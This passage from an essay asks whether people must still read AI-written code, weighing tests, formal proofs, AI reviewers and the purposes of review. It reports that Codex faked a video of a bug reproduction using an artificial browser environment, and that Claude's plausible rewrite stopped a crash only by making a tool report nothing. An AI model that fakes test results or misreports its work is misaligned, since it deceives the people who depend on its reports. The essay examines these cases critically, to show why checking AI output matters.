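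Luu finds that AI systems are poor at making these choices. People he has talked to who care about testing say that the tests AI systems write by default range from worthless to marginally useful. When he asks an AI system to build a random tester, it usually finds real bugs within minutes, but he has to direct the work because the AI skips things that a person writing one in a hurry would include. Others have had better results. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a model that tested zlib, a widely used compression library, through a dozen entry points without step-by-step instructions. The model found bugs that zlib's existing regular random testing didn't reach.

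Somebody also has to check that the tests really ran. In 2025 Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before one change and failing after it. When Luu tried this by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

### Proofs

A proof can show that code meets its specification for every input. The specification states in a formal language what the code must do, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof. A person who trusts the checker can read only the specification and skip both the code and the proof.

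The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its C code behaves as its specification requires. Klein (2009) gives these figures:

| Part | Lines | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4,900 | About 4 person-months |
| C code | 8,700 | 2.2 person-years, including a prototype |
| Proof | 200,000 | About 20 person-years, including research and tools |

The first two line counts aren't directly comparable because the specification is written in the proof checker's language. In that language, the code is 15,000 lines long, so a person who reads only the specification has about a third as much to read. Klein adds that the specification's concepts are simpler.

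Writing seL4's formal specification took about 15 percent as much work as writing its code, whereas Wentworth expected specifying code formally to take at least as much work as writing it. The team did, however, make some 300 changes to the specification while working on the first part of the proof. The proof itself took about nine times as much work as the code. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the verification found another 144, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*.

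Klein lists the guarantee's limits. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code work correctly, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. It also can't show that the specification describes what users expect.

AI systems have since made proofs much easier to produce. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7, without help from a proof expert, proved all 318 statements in a library where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proves up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), the researchers guided Claude Code and reviewed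 its work but wrote none of the formal proof.

Agents can also write both a program and its proof. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent produced 1,859 lines of verified code, which a tool then turned into 2,848 lines of C++. De Moura reports that Claude converted zlib to Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. According to a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer conference, the proof was 32,000 lines long.

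That requirement fits in one sentence, so the person relying on the proof has very little to read. But the theorem holds only for data smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes), a limit that the sentence leaves out. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the requirement, even though they save no space. The theorem doesn't show that the program can read files compressed by other software, which is one reason the converted library also had to pass zlib's existing tests.

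A programmer later gave an AI agent a weekend to attack the verified zlib, without telling it that the code was verified. In 105 million random runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code but two bugs outside it (kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). One was in the unverified code that reads archive files, and the other was in the software that runs every Lean program. A 156-byte file with a false size in its header could trigger either bug. The result is good evidence for verification, and shows why a reviewer has to know which parts of a program the proof leaves out.

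Proof checkers can have faults too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug in the small core that checks every proof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to have any theorem accepted. De Moura's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes an already published, AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture that relied on the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits used a different flaw to write a short, bogus proof of the theorem. That proof used an option that makes Lean rely on its own compiler. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so a reader who knew to look would have noticed the extra assumption. Such bugs are rare, and a second, independent checker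 catches many of them.

### Is the specification just more code?

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez objects that a specification precise enough to produce a working program has to become code, or something very like it. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) examines a document that OpenAI says a coding agent can use to build OpenAI's program Symphony. The document contains database fields, formulas and whole algorithms, and is a sixth as long as the program. When Gonzalez gave it to Claude Code and asked for a version in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs and couldn't complete a simple task.

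Symphony's document is a prompt written mostly in English, so no checker could have compared the finished program with it. A checker can use a formal specification, but the specification has to be precise, and de Moura partly accepts Gonzalez's point. He suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification, then having an AI system write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result. The specification is then code, but a person can read it easily. For Spinellis's two versions of quicksort, a reviewer could read the 19-line textbook version and skip the library's 130 lines.

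How much reading this saves depends on the program. However intricate a sorting program is, its specification is only that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. It saves less for business rules. A formal statement of how `order_total` should calculate the price would contain the same minimum, the same percentage and nearly the same formula as the code. But the rule "one use per paid order" is much quicker to read than every file that calls the function, and trying to prove that the code follows it would have exposed the fault.

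Somebody also has to choose the rules. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that write both the specifications and the proofs. They produced more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. This is an efficient way to find bugs, but a person who wants to approve the autopilot based on those theorems has to read them to learn whether they cover anything that matters.

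### Why nobody reads a compiler's output

Supporters of using code without reading it often point to compilers. Programmers once wrote a processor's instructions by hand, and some distrusted languages such as C because a compiler would choose the instructions for them. Today almost nobody reads what a compiler produces, so perhaps people will soon stop reading what agents produce.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025) gives three reasons why the comparison with compilers fails. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the program it translates, and any failure to do so is a bug. The same prompt can produce different code each time. Prompts are also ambiguous. For example, "add error handling" could mean catching errors, checking inputs or keeping a log.

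Even a prompt that looks exact can be ambiguous. The company asked three leading models of the time to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three produced `n + 1`. But in C, adding one to the largest possible integer has no defined result, while Python gives a larger number. A newer model might mention the difference, but the function alone doesn't show what the C programmer wanted to happen in that case.

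The company's engineer also reviewed a change that Claude had proposed to Vendetect, a tool he had written to detect copied code. The tool had crashed, and Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function and rewrote it. The explanation seemed plausible to the engineer, who hadn't looked at the function for months. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool now reported nothing. The real cause of the crash was two files in the user's project whose names differed only in capitalization.

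Of the three reasons, unpredictability matters least. A compiler that made the same mistake every time would be predictable but useless, and an agent that wrote different code each time would be fine as long as every version was right. Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because they have already read its input. The C program specifies exactly what should happen, and the compiler's developers and users have tested the translation on an enormous number of other programs. A prompt seldom specifies exactly what should happen, and nobody has used the agent's new code before.

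The comparison would work better if the agent's input were a formal specification and its output came with a proof. Trail of Bits recommends developing such tools. Until they exist, it advises treating an agent's code like that of a junior developer who has never seen the codebase.

### AI reviewers

Most firms in Chen and Stratton's study already use AI tools to review code. If those tools found nearly every fault and rarely raised false alarms, people could read much less code.

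Both rates are hard to measure. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI reviewers' comments on 350 pull requests with those of human reviewers. This measures agreement with people, who missed between a third and a half of the known faults in the experiments described earlier. An AI reviewer could repeat every human comment and still overlook many faults, and if it found one that no person had noticed, there would be no human comment to match it against. Only one of the 350 pull requests was a security fix, so the benchmark also provides little evidence about security faults, which tend to do the most damage.

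*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. When AI agents took part, teams often reached decisions faster, but the reviews weren't better. Houck reports better results for RADAR, Meta's automated reviewer. Developers later reversed the changes RADAR handled about a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR handles only lower-risk changes, so the lower rates may be due as much to which changes Meta gives it as to the quality of its reviews.

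The number of false alarms depends heavily on how people set up the reviewer. Luu knows a programmer who spent a day sorting through security reports that Anthropic had sent from its Mythos model. The reports mixed real weaknesses with many false ones. With a somewhat weaker model, Luu produced a long stream of reports with no known false alarms, because he had other agents independently reproduce each bug.

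A reported fault is usually quick to confirm, as in Leike's proposal, but a clean report is much weaker evidence. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer catches 70 and never raises a false alarm. Of the 930 changes that get a clean report, 30, or about 3 percent, are still faulty. A second reviewer that also catches 70 percent, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would leave nine faulty changes. But a second review by the same model may miss the same 30. The danger is greatest when an agent reviews its own code, since it may repeat the misreading that caused the fault.

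Events in October 2026 showed both the strength of AI reviewers and the limits of a clean report. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, had released emergency patches for two critical flaws found by AI systems. The flaws let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in. They had gone unfixed even though PHP is old, its code is public, and many people depend on it.

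Researchers suspected one weakness in 2024 but couldn't work out how to exploit it, according to a BBC correspondent quoted in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026). AI-assisted research then produced a working attack. Confirming a suspected fault can thus be the hard part when nobody has an input that triggers it. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further serious flaw five days after the emergency patches, so it would have been a mistake to take the patches as proof that PHP was safe.

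### What review is for

Houck thinks that comparing code review with other methods only by how well they find faults leaves out much of its value. Through review, teams also share knowledge of their system, come to feel responsible for one another's code, and teach junior engineers how experienced ones think. He wants AI systems to handle routine checks so that people can concentrate on changes that need judgement. Developers in earlier research he worked on asked for the same thing, and didn't want AI systems to merge changes on their own. The RADAR team itself acknowledges that automated review could reduce the spread of knowledge.

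Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, debated this with Houck on a panel and then replied in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026). She agrees that teams need shared understanding but asks why they should wait until the code is finished to create it. She writes that "we need engineers to understand systems, not diffs," and would have them design together, work in pairs, automate whatever a program can check, and review only exceptional changes, such as those that affect security or that the team feels unsure about.

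Her approach moves the work of understanding without removing it. In the earlier table, both changes take 90 minutes to write, so pairing on either one would take 180 person-minutes. Having one person write and another review would take 135 for the routine change and 220 for the concurrency change. Pairing therefore takes more time for easy changes and less for hard ones. If an agent writes the code, the pair only need to work out the request and the design together, which takes 100 person-minutes on the same figures, plus the time needed to check the result.

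William Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, goes much further and makes "I will not read a line of this code" a fixed rule for his own work, though he admits that it isn't safe to stop reading. He writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a user would. Automatic rules block common agent mistakes, such as duplicated code and meaningless tests. Several AI models then review each change. He gives one only the diff, another the whole codebase and a third only the specification, so that they are less likely to miss the same problems.

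Whether Martin would catch the fault in `order_total` depends on what he tried. If he entered a discount code, looked at the basket and paid, he would see the right price. If he created a code valid for two orders and opened the basket three times before paying, he would see the discount disappear. Martin says that when everything passes, he knows of nothing to fix, but there could still be faults.

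Martin also concedes that reviewing was how people learned the codebase and kept up with their colleagues' work, and that teams will have to find another way to do this. The purposes of review don't all depend on comprehension to the same degree:

| Purpose | If nobody reads the code |
|---|---|
| Finding violations of a stated requirement | Possible as far as tests or proofs cover the requirement |
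| Noticing that a requirement is missing | Partly possible, by using the program or trying to specify it formally |
| Keeping code consistent with the codebase | Partly possible, with automatic rules and AI reviewers |
| Sharing knowledge of the system | Possible if people design it together, though they won't know how the agent carried out the design |
| Being able to repair the code by hand | Lost until somebody studies the code |

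The last row matters most for Grinberg's standard. Martin answers that the agent will do the repairs, so a person seldom needs this ability. If he is right, skipping this work saves a lot of time. Suppose understanding each change at review takes 20 minutes, or 1,000 minutes for 50 changes. A team that skips this might later find one change that its agents can't repair. Learning that code could then take somebody five hours, because the code around it is unfamiliar too. The team would still have saved 700 minutes. If four of the 50 changes needed such a repair, it would have lost 200 minutes, in addition to whatever the shop lost while customers couldn't pay.
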